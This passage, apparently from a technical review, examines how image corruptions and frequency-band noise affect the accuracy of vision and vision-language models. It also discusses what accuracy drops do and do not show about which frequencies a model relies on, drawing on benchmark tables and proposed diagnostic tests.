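| Halve the contrast | 0.65, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 33% | 0% |
| Blur (half of each pixel plus a quarter of each neighbour) | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 67% | 0% |
| Add a four-cycle wave | 0.9, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 | 100% | 100% |

The blur and the contrast change would have no effect on a plain grey row, so their labels would be undefined. A label measured on everyday photographs may therefore be wrong for X-rays or textiles.

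Researchers also disagree about the frequency labels of some corruptions. *Models Out of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) classifies snow as low-frequency, while the FastDINOv2 study (Zhang and colleagues) classifies it as mid-frequency. Image size may explain the difference, since the first label comes from 32-pixel images and the second is for much larger ones.

Subtraction requires a clean counterpart for each corrupted photograph, and CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10 networks, has none. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues instead calculated the difference between the average spectra of the two datasets for each class, and found that the shift was mostly at low frequencies. This label is weaker because two sets of photographs can have the same average spectrum and still look very different.

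### Where the prediction works

Yin and colleagues plotted each network's change in accuracy, relative to an ordinarily trained network, against the high-frequency share of each of the 15 corruption families in CIFAR-10-C. With both noise training and adversarial training, the gains were larger for corruptions with a higher share. Noise training raised accuracy on shot noise from 68% to 92% but cut accuracy on fog from 90% to 72%. The table gives changes in percentage points for nine of the families. The last column is for a network trained and tested on images filtered to remove everything above 7 cycles in either direction.

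| Family | Ordinary accuracy | Noise training | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | +28.8 | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | +24.6 | +15.0 | +6.7 |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | +23.7 | +23.4 | +30.9 |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | +16.7 | +12.1 | +18.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | +6.3 | +9.4 | +16.6 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | −0.9 | −1.0 | +6.1 |
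| Brightness | 94.9% | −2.5 | −7.9 | −5.0 |
| Fog | 90.0% | −18.0 | −17.3 | −8.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3% | −25.2 | −5.3 | −13.1 |

The share predicts the direction of the change better than its size. The low-pass filter removes 78% of the energy of white noise, yet it helps with shot noise much less than noise training does, probably because the network behind the filter was not trained to handle the noise that remains. The losses on brightness mostly reflect the two trained networks' lower accuracy on clean images rather than their frequency profiles.

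A filter that does the opposite gives some further support. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues removed only the mean brightness and the purely horizontal and vertical patterns. Accuracy rose from 57% to 65% on fog and from 44% to 49% on contrast, but fell from 45% to 40% on Gaussian noise. The equivalent filter on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on every corruption family, though by less on fog and contrast than on noise.

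Fridovich-Keil and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on clean images, AugMix images or images with Gaussian noise, and found a similar pattern. Networks were more accurate on a corruption when its spectrum was closer to that of their training images. The researchers infer this from a few families of corruption, such as noise, on which the noise-trained networks did well. They do not report a correlation between spectral distance and accuracy.

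### The fog-noise experiment

A corruption's effect on accuracy depends on more than its spectrum, so training on noise with the same spectrum may not protect a network against it. Yin and colleagues trained on fog noise, which matches the typical strength of the fog corruption at each frequency and orientation. This helped against low-frequency waves, but accuracy on the fog corruption fell at every severity.

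| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

Some of this may be a general loss of accuracy, since the network was already 5 points worse on the mildest fog, but the gap grew to 28 points at the highest severity. Averaged over severities, training on fog noise gave 75.5% accuracy on fog, not much better than the 71.9% from training on white noise.

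The way the benchmark creates fog suggests one reason. Its code blends the image with a cloudy pattern $h$:

$$C(x)=wx+(1-w)h,\qquad C(x)-x=(1-w)(h-x)$$

As the fog gets thicker, $w$ gets smaller and the picture loses contrast. Part of the difference between the foggy picture and the original is therefore the negative of the original. Fog noise keeps the picture at full contrast and adds blotches unrelated to it.

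An amplitude spectrum can't be used to distinguish these cases, because it leaves out phase. The three differences below have identical amplitudes at every frequency, but each changes the row with two dots differently.

| Difference, first four pixels | Result | Appearance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.15, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.65, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | Fainter dots |
| 0.15, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05 | 0.95, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | Stronger dots |
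| −0.05, 0.15, −0.05, −0.05 | 0.75, 0.55, 0.35, 0.35 | Dots smeared to the right |

An average spectrum also doesn't show which changes occur together. Fog weakens all of a picture's waves at once, but in fog noise, each wave has a separate random strength.

Yin and colleagues propose a different explanation. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies much more easily than low ones, because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Training with low-frequency noise would then take away information that the network can't replace.

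Another of their experiments makes it less likely that low contrast alone explains why fog is difficult. They trained networks on nearly all the corruptions except one, then tested them on the one left out. Accuracy on contrast rose from 82% to 90%, but accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, even though the training for the fog test included brightness and contrast. If low contrast were the main difficulty in fog, training on low-contrast images should have helped more. However, the training images also included several kinds of noise, and training on noise alone reduces accuracy on fog, so the noise may have offset a gain from the low-contrast images.

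### Profiles of many networks

Yin and colleagues tested only a few networks. Gavrikov and Keuper compared the frequency channels of their 48 ResNet-50s with average accuracy on ImageNet-C, on the newer corruptions of Mintun and colleagues, and on a set of naturally difficult photographs. Channel width correlated strongly with accuracy, though with many outliers, while the channel's centre did not correlate with it at all. Peak sensitivity was nearly the same for most networks, so it is useless for telling them apart. The thresholds were measured in coarse steps, which probably explains part of this poor result, so a more precise profile might predict accuracy better.

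The relationships also depended on how the networks were trained, and often differed between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that none of the properties they measured predicts robustness as a whole.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues had more success with another frequency-based measure. They replaced the amplitudes of one image with those of another in 100 steps while keeping the phases, which leaves the objects recognisable, and counted how many steps it took for a network's answer to change. Among 33 versions of CLIP, this measure often explained at least 90% of the variance in accuracy on corrupted or newly collected images.

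Those 33 versions are blends of the original and retrained weights of three networks, so many of them are nearly identical. A close fit among them is therefore weak evidence about networks in general. On pruned CIFAR-10 networks, the same measure explained less than half of the differences in accuracy under high-frequency corruptions. No measure in the study was consistently the best predictor.

### Similarity to the training images

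Mintun and colleagues predict robustness from the training images instead of from frequencies. They feed images to a network before and after an alteration $t$, and average the change in its last hidden layer $\hat f$:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Two alterations count as similar if they change this layer in similar ways. The distance between a training method and a corruption is then

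$$d=\min_{a}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

where $a$ runs over 100,000 random alterations from the training method and $c$ over random examples of the corruption.

The formula uses the closest alteration, not the average one, because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had it.

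To test the measure, they took nine simple image alterations, five geometric and four of colour, and trained a network on each of the 512 possible combinations. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruption families. (A value of 1 would mean that distance and error rank the training methods in the same order.) Training with sideways shifts, for example, helped with motion blur, because some training images were overlays of shifted copies, which look blurred.

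The measure worked poorly for brightness, and the distance between fog and AutoAugment did not predict AutoAugment's error on fog. The method also requires knowing how a network was trained, so testers can't use it on a commercial model whose training data is secret.

If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues built their own benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, from the ten of 30 candidate corruption types that were least similar to ImageNet-C by a related distance. They built CIFAR-10-C-bar the same way. The table shows how many points lower the average error was with each training method than with ordinary training. DeepAugment alters images by passing them through a network and distorting its internal computations.

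| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAugment | 7.6 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 15.9 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 10.0 | 3.3 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | – | – | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix kept 60% to 70% of its advantage on the new corruptions, while Patch Gaussian kept a third on CIFAR-10 and an eighth on ImageNet. Although Patch Gaussian trains models on noise, it reduced the error on single-frequency noise by only 2.3 points. A high score on ordinary noise therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to noise at one frequency.

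Even the new averages depend heavily on which corruptions they include. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error by 31 points on single-frequency noise but by only about 2 on "inverse sparkles". If the average left out two of the ten corruption types, a checkerboard and a kind of dotted noise, the errors of AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would be 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training.

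### Newer networks

In their tests of DINOv2, Zhang and colleagues did not find the trade-off reported in 2019, in which training with noise improves accuracy on noisy images but reduces it on foggy ones. They measured the effects of starting training with small images and of adding patches of noise, separately and together. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on their 100-class version of ImageNet-C.

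| Test images | Small images first | Noise patches | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Gaussian noise | −2.5 | +27.0 | +25.4 |
| Shot noise | −2.0 | +24.4 | +24.3 |
| Gaussian blur | −2.4 | −1.8 | +0.1 |
| Pixelation | −1.3 | −0.5 | −2.6 |
| Fog | +1.2 | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| Contrast | +3.8 | +1.9 | +4.6 |

Starting training with small images slightly improved accuracy on fog and contrast and slightly reduced it on noise, which fits a frequency explanation. Adding patches of noise to training images greatly improved accuracy on noise without the expected losses on fog and contrast. The rest of each image stays clean, which may be why the network doesn't lose the information it needs in fog.

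With both changes, the average accuracy of these small networks on the 100-class test rose by 6 points, and about 85% of that gain came from the four noise families. The average gain did not carry over when Zhang and colleagues trained a larger network on all of ImageNet. Its average error on ImageNet-C was 56.7%, against 56.5% for standard DINOv2 training, though the faster method still saved a lot of computation.

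The effect of a corruption also depends on the task. In *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions*, Usama, Asim and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA 1.5 on questions about text in images (TextVQA-C) and about objects and their positions (GQA-C). At the highest severity, elastic distortion lowered accuracy by 5.9 points on the text questions and 13.2 points on the object questions. Both tasks use the same image encoder, so a profile of the encoder alone could not have predicted this difference.

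Usama and colleagues attribute their results to transformers' preference for low frequencies, but they did not measure the spectra of the corruptions. They argue that this preference makes the model vulnerable to high-frequency noise, whereas Park and Kim used a similar idea to explain why transformers resist such noise. Some of Usama and colleagues' descriptions of their results are also unreliable. They write that contrast changes have little effect on the object questions, but their reported accuracies imply a loss of 9.8 points on those questions and 5.9 on the text questions. They also describe glass blur as both the least harmful blur for reading text and one of the most harmful.

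### From synthetic corruptions to real photographs

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, for example as road or pedestrian. All the networks were trained on Cityscapes, a set of ordinary street photographs. They compared the networks' scores on artificially corrupted Cityscapes images, at severity 3, with the networks' scores on ACDC, a set of photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

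| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 15 families | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Scores on synthetic snow predicted scores on real snow well, even though the two look different to people. Scores on synthetic fog explained only about 12% of the variance in scores on real fog, and scores on synthetic frost predicted those better. The brightness corruption explained little of the variance in scores on night images, which is not surprising because it makes images lighter. That result is little evidence of how well artificial darkness would work.

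Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are reliable for comparing networks. This conclusion is reasonable for the average, but a correlation between scores doesn't show that the accuracy drops are of similar size. The correlation may also arise partly because better networks score higher on almost any test. For fog, predicting real performance from a frequency profile is unreliable at both steps, because the spectrum poorly predicts accuracy under synthetic fog, which in turn poorly predicts accuracy under real fog.

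Earlier studies of image classifiers disagreed about whether robustness to synthetic corruptions carries over to real ones. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it does when a network represents the two similarly, and that the studies may have disagreed because they used different corruptions. If so, testers could choose synthetic corruptions by measuring their similarity to photographs from the setting where the model will be used.

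More tests now use photographs with real corruptions. *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) sorts corruptions by whether they disturb shape or texture, not by frequency. Its RWIC-VQA benchmark has 1,153 questions about photographs with real noise, blur, rain, snow or haze. GPT-4o wrote the questions and people checked them. When a photograph had no clean version, GPT-4o saw only the degraded one, so the questions may favour details that are still visible. Far fewer than 1,153 of the questions may be useful, since *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that most samples in current datasets do little to separate models.

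Real photographs are harder to analyse because they seldom have an exact clean counterpart. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies how far into a language model restoring the clean image's information can still correct a wrong answer. Its 543 real low-light photographs had no clean versions, so this repair was impossible. A substitute test replaced the image information with that of a grey image and gave a boundary 2.25 to 2.57 layers earlier than the prediction from clean images. Either real darkness or the change of test could explain the difference.

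*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) avoids the problem by photographing 2,000 existing images under controlled light and camera settings, which produced 202,000 pictures. Existing digital alterations did not cover the changes caused by these settings, and adding the changes to training improved robustness even on conventional benchmarks. Each picture has a known original, so a tester could also compute the spectrum of the real damage. The picture and its original would have to be aligned very precisely, because even a one-pixel shift creates false high-frequency differences along edges.

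## Does an accuracy drop show which frequencies a model relies on?

An accuracy drop under band noise shows that a model is sensitive to the band. Researchers often go further and say that the model relies on the band, meaning that it uses the image's own content there to reach its answers. That conclusion takes three steps:

1. Noise in the band lowers the model's accuracy.
2. The noise does this by hiding information that the image contains in the band.
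3. The model was therefore using that information when it classified the clean image.

Subramanian and colleagues call the bands with the highest noise sensitivity the more useful ones for recognition, and Yin and colleagues treat robustness to high-frequency noise as a sign that a network uses low frequencies. Both infer which frequencies a model uses from its sensitivity to noise. The experiments establish only the sensitivity, and the inference from it to use rests on an assumption about how the noise works, which can be false.

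### Sensitivity without reliance

A hypothetical linear classifier, the idle-weight model, receives two numbers per image, the strengths of a coarse wave and a fine wave. They are scaled so that equal changes in either strength change the image by the same norm. The coarse strength is +2 in one class and −2 in the other. The fine strength is 0 in every training image, so training never corrects its arbitrary initial weight. The model's score is the coarse strength plus three times the fine strength.

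A second classifier, the redundant model, trained on images in which both waves are +2 in one class and −2 in the other. Its score is the sum of the two waves' values. The table shows each model's accuracy on images like its training images, with added noise of standard deviation 3.

| Test | Idle-weight model | Redundant model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images | 100% | 100% |
| Noise on the coarse wave | 75% | 91% |
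| Noise on the fine wave | 59% | 91% |
| Coarse wave removed | 50% | 100% |
| Fine wave removed | 100% | 100% |
| Fine wave removed, then noise added in its place | 59% | 75% |

The idle-weight model is least accurate when noise is added to the fine wave, even though it learned nothing from that wave. The redundant model uses both waves, but removing either one doesn't lower its accuracy because the other is enough. So a noise test can suggest that a model uses a band when it doesn't, and a filtering test can fail to detect a band that the model uses.

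The last row helps to separate the two cases. With the same noise, the redundant model scores 91% if the image's own fine wave is present and 75% if it isn't, so the wave adds 16 percentage points to its accuracy. The wave makes no difference to the idle-weight model's accuracy.

### Other ways in which noise lowers accuracy

**Imitation.** Noise can affect a model as if it were a feature of another class. The closest evidence is in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025), which kept only about 5% of the frequencies in photographs of window screens. A ResNet-18 recognised 94% of these filtered images but only 66% of the complete ones. A small set of frequency components is evidently enough for the model to predict "window screen", so noise made of similar components might cause the same prediction for a picture of a dog. Wang and colleagues didn't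 add noise, so their study doesn't show this effect.

A tester can check for imitation by counting the wrong answers for each predicted class. If one class accounts for a large share of them, imitation is a likely cause, although a network that has lost the information it needs may also predict one class most of the time.

**Shifted statistics.** Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the output $x$ of a unit with a mean and standard deviation stored during training:

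$$\hat x=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a unit that responds to fine texture has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on clean images, and noise raises its average output to 2. After normalization with the clean-image statistics, the next layer receives values around 2 instead of 0, as if every surface were heavily textured, even though the image may still contain all the information needed for a correct prediction.

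Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, tested how much of the damage comes from such shifts. They recalculated the stored values from 32 unlabelled corrupted images and left the network's weights unchanged. The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet-C.

| Network | Original statistics | New statistics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 | 35.4% | 45.5% |
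| ResNet-50 | 39.2% | 48.7% |
| DenseNet-161 | 47.6% | 54.7% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 48.3% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 58.1% | 63.3% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean images correctly, so the new statistics recovered about a quarter of the accuracy it had lost. The corrupted images stayed the same, so lost information can't explain that quarter of the drop. Benz and colleagues did not test band noise, for which the share could be larger or smaller. Their method also doesn't apply to most transformers, which calculate these statistics separately for each image.

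A network may fail under frequency-restricted noise simply because it wasn't trained on such noise. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, a network trained on noisy images was far more accurate under high-frequency noise than an ordinary one. The noisy images must therefore still have contained enough information for a much higher score, so much of the original drop came from the network and not from a lack of information in the images. This doesn't tell us which band the original network relied on, because the network trained on noisy images may have switched to frequencies that the noise disturbs less.

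**Mixing of bands.** A linear filter keeps each frequency separate, but the nonlinear steps in a network don't. If a unit squares the sum of two waves with 40 and 43 cycles per image, the result includes

$$2\cos(40t)\cos(43t)=\cos(3t)+\cos(83t)$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to $2\pi$ across the image. Fine noise has now produced a coarse pattern with 3 cycles, which can interfere with coarse information deeper in the network. The accuracy drop appears under high-frequency noise even though the network needed the low frequencies.

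Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Same Answer, Different Representations* that vision-language models depend on how low and high frequencies line up. Adding low-frequency, high-frequency or full-spectrum noise to the images for 400 multiple-choice questions changed about half of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers in each case. A model that depends on how the bands line up could produce this result, but so could one that uses them separately. The noise formula also doesn't equalize energy across the bands. And half is surprisingly high, since ordinary Gaussian noise changed only 2.9% of the same model's answers in a side test on 100 other images. The questions and noise settings differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason for caution about the larger one.

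### Why noise and filtering can disagree

Completely filtering out a band removes all the information in it, while noise of limited strength removes only some. An ideal observer who knew exactly what the tester had done would never do worse with the noise than with the filter, because they could ignore the noisy band. If a real model does worse with the noise, something other than missing information must cause part of its accuracy drop.

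The opposite can happen too. Filtered images look unnatural, and a network that has never seen one may fail for that reason.

The disagreement has a long history in research on how people read letters. Experimenters who use noise find that a fairly narrow range of frequencies matters. *Spatial frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision* (Chung, Legge and Tjan, 2002) puts the centre of that range at 1 to 3 cycles per letter and cites a width of about two octaves. But *Higher contrast requirements for recognizing low pass–filtered letters* (Kwon and Legge, 2013) reports that people can identify 80% of letters after a filter has removed the detail above 0.9 cycles per letter, which includes most or all of that range.

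Such a letter contains about as much detail as a 2×2 grid of samples. Four samples that are each black or white can form only 16 patterns, too few for 26 letters, so readers presumably also use shades of grey. According to the paper's title, people need more contrast to read these letters. The conflict with the noise results is milder than it first appears, because a range two octaves wide and centred near 1 cycle per letter would extend down to about 0.5.

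Majaj, Pelli, Kurshan and Palomares ran both kinds of test in 2002. As Young and Smithson describe the results, people kept using the same frequency channel when filtered noise covered it, even though switching to another would have avoided some of the noise. When the experimenters filtered the letters instead, the channel shifted towards the remaining frequencies, but by less than the letters' frequencies had changed. Filtering the letters thus changed the channel that the experimenters wanted to measure, so a person who uses low frequencies to read a blurred letter does not necessarily use them to read a sharp one.

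Frequencies outside a narrow channel can still carry information about a letter. Oruc and Landy, in *Letter identification*, point out that all bands help to tell letters apart, and that people come about equally close to ideal performance in each of them. They also dispute that the channel is fixed, so how freely people can switch between frequencies remains unsettled.

A trained network can't decide to switch, but a similar result can arise with fixed weights, as the redundant model shows. For both people and networks, the comparison is most informative when the same observer takes both tests. *Effect of luminance noise on the object frequencies mediating letter identification* used this design. Its three observers identified low-pass and high-pass filtered letters, with and without white noise, and complete letters in filtered noise.

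### Training on part of the spectrum

A researcher can also remove frequencies from the training images to test what a network could learn from the remaining bands, but this does not show what a network learns from unfiltered images.

Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on severely filtered ImageNet photographs. With only low frequencies, the pictures looked like simple blobs of colour, but accuracy was still above 30%. With only high frequencies, it was above 50%, although people could hardly see anything in the images until the researchers rescaled them for display. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. Both ends of the spectrum therefore contain a great deal of information about the class, and an ordinary network might use either or both. The high scores on filtered images do not show which it uses, because each tested network had been trained on images filtered in the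 same way.

Networks don't always rely on the most useful band. Şirin and colleagues studied tasks that depend on texture, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They trained ResNet-50s on complete images, then removed one narrow group of frequencies at a time from the test images and recorded how much accuracy fell. Most of the loss came from removing a few of the lowest frequencies, so by this measure the networks relied heavily on them.

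They then trained new networks from scratch after removing those frequencies from both the training and test images. Ordinary accuracy rose by as much as 10%. On CIFAR-10, where objects have recognisable shapes, the gain was only 0.6%, with a spread of 0.3% between runs. The low frequencies had apparently given the first networks an easy but inferior cue, such as background shading, which kept them from learning the finer patterns.

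The largest gain, up to 40%, was on images with mild fog. The researchers added the fog before they removed the low frequencies, so they probably removed some of the fog too, which may explain part of the gain. Photographs with new backgrounds provide a fairer test. Removing the low frequencies also helped a network that was trained on pictures from four settings, such as grass or water, and tested on a different one, by 8% in one case and 4% in another.

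These results show that the first networks relied on low frequencies, in the sense that they failed without them. But the task did not require those frequencies, and better information was available elsewhere.

### The search for frequency shortcuts

Wang and colleagues looked for a stronger kind of reliance, in which a small set of frequencies is enough for a network to recognise a class. Trying every combination is impossible, so they searched in stages:

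1. Divide the spectrum into large square patches and choose 60% of them at random.
2. Remove all other frequencies from the training images and measure the network's error on each class.
3. Repeat with many random choices and keep the best few for each class.
4. Divide these into smaller patches and start again.

After six stages, about 5% of the spectrum was left ($0.6^6\approx0.047$). The search tried 5,500 combinations and took about nine days for a ResNet-18. The researchers then kept only the frequencies the search had selected in the test images. The table shows how many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes each network still recognised at three success rates. CCT is a compact transformer that also uses convolutions.

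| Network | Above 10% | Above 50% | Above 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 3 |

Strong shortcuts were thus uncommon, except perhaps in CCT. A random search can miss some, so the true numbers may be higher.

The success rates may also be too high because they count only pictures that really belong to the class. If the filter left a mesh-like pattern in every photograph, a network could label everything "window screen" and get a perfect score for that class. Applying each filter to pictures of other classes would show how often the network mislabels them. Such mislabelling might explain why the network recognised window screens better after filtering, though Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the network's dependence on simple texture.

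A shortcut doesn't necessarily make a network fragile. CCT and ResNet-50 had nearly the same clean accuracy, 80.6% and 80.1%, but CCT scored 57.7% on ImageNet-C against 48.9% for ResNet-50. Under corruptions, the networks generally did better on shortcut classes than on others, but they generally did worse on shortcut classes when tested on drawings, toys and other renditions that lack the original texture. On CIFAR-10, repeated searches found different sets of frequencies that left similar-looking patterns, such as stripes at different angles in pictures of aeroplanes. A network may therefore rely on a kind of pattern that many sets of frequencies can produce.

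### A correlation that did not survive training

Shao and colleagues asked in May 2026 whether frequency explains why some networks resist adversarial attacks. They studied ResNet-18s, each with an inner layer trained to match recorded activity in one of seven regions of a person's visual cortex. Networks matched to later regions, which process more complex features, resisted attacks better.

To estimate reliance, the researchers attacked each network and measured the frequencies of the perturbations that succeeded. They then computed rank correlations between the share of energy in each band and the gain in robustness across ten networks, seven matched to the brain and three controls.

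| Cycles per image | Correlation with robustness |
| --- | --- |
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

Noise disrupts people's object recognition most in the band from 28 to 56 cycles, called the human channel. A correlation of 0.98 does not by itself show that using this band makes a network robust.

Shao and colleagues tested that idea by changing the training images. They scrambled the phase outside the human channel in 30% or 50% of them, so that only this band kept its normal structure. The perturbations then had more of their energy in the human channel, as intended, but the networks became easier to fool, and more so with 50% than with 30%. Training that favoured both the human channel and the lowest frequencies also reduced robustness.

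Training on scrambled pictures doesn't always seem to do harm, since the networks trained to favour low frequencies alone also saw scrambled images and were as robust as ordinary ones or slightly more so. Their gains were small compared with those of networks trained to match the brain, even though their shift in frequencies was much larger. Robustness fell when the researchers scrambled only the human channel, but it fell further when they scrambled only the lowest frequencies. They conclude that the change in frequencies is probably a by-product of learning more brain-like representations. Consistent with this, the networks that favoured certain bands showed little or no increase in similarity to brain activity.

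The word "reliance" is a problem here because an attack finds the changes to which a network is most sensitive. In the idle-weight model, the smallest successful attack would put 90% of its energy into the fine wave, which carries no information about the class. The perturbations of Shao and colleagues are not band noise, but the same objection applies to them. The experiment is strong evidence against one explanation of adversarial robustness, but it doesn't show which bands the networks used to classify clean images.

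### Stable answers can hide a change

A model may respond to noise in a band even if its accuracy does not drop, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. When Wani and colleagues shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels, 694 of Qwen3-VL-2B's 27,944 answers went from correct to wrong and 618 went from wrong to correct. Accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points, but about 6% of the answers changed.

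The model's internal state can also change while its answer stays the same. Wani and colleagues measured how far the representation moved after each alteration, as a percentage of the typical distance between two unrelated images. It moved 4% for sideways shifts and 9% for rotations. It moved 78% for text such as "Answer is B" printed on the picture, although the text changed only 19% of the answers.

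That last figure is an average that appears to include the images whose answers changed, and the distance varied enormously from image to image. The measurement also used freely worded answers, so differences in wording account for some of the distance. A measurement taken just before the model started its answer avoids this problem, and there too the printed text had by far the largest effect. In another model, Gemma-3-4B, the text moved the representation by only about 18% of the usual distance between images, with a similar share of changed answers, so large hidden changes are not a general rule.

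Printed text isn't confined to a frequency band, but Wani and colleagues saw a related effect with band noise. They tracked the margin, the gap in log-probability between the model's chosen answer and the runner-up. In the examples they show, the margin shrank steadily as the noise grew, even while the answer stayed the same. By recording the margin, a tester can detect an effect too weak to change accuracy. A shrinking margin doesn't show that the model relies on those frequencies, since noise that merely misleads the model can also shrink it.

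### Tests that would support a claim of reliance

A convincing case that a model relies on particular frequencies needs several tests on the same model and images, at several noise strengths. Each test below makes a different alternative explanation less likely.

| Test | Result that supports reliance | Rival explanation it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the band, or scramble its phase | Accuracy falls | The band contains nothing the model uses |
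| Add the same noise with and without the image's own content in the band | Accuracy is higher with the content | The noise only misleads the model, by imitation, mixing or an idle weight |
| Recalculate batch normalisation statistics from noisy images | Most of the drop remains | Shifted statistics |
| Count the wrong answers by class | No class attracts an unusual share | Imitation |
| Exchange the band between two photographs of different classes | The answer often follows the exchanged band | Unfamiliar input |

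The second test is the most direct because the noise is identical in both conditions and only the image's own content differs. It can still fail if the noise is strong enough to reduce accuracy to its floor in both conditions. The exchange has the advantage of using only content from real photographs, although their edges may no longer line up.

Different claims about a frequency band need different tests. If accuracy under the same noise is higher when the band contains the image's own content, the model can use the band. If accuracy on clean images also falls when the tester removes the band, and falls less when the tester removes other bands with similar energy, the model needs the band for those images. To show that the band is enough on its own, the tester has to remove everything else and check that pictures of other classes don't get the same label. To show that relying on a band makes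 networks more robust, the tester has to train networks to use that band, as Shao and colleagues did, and then measure both their reliance and their robustness.
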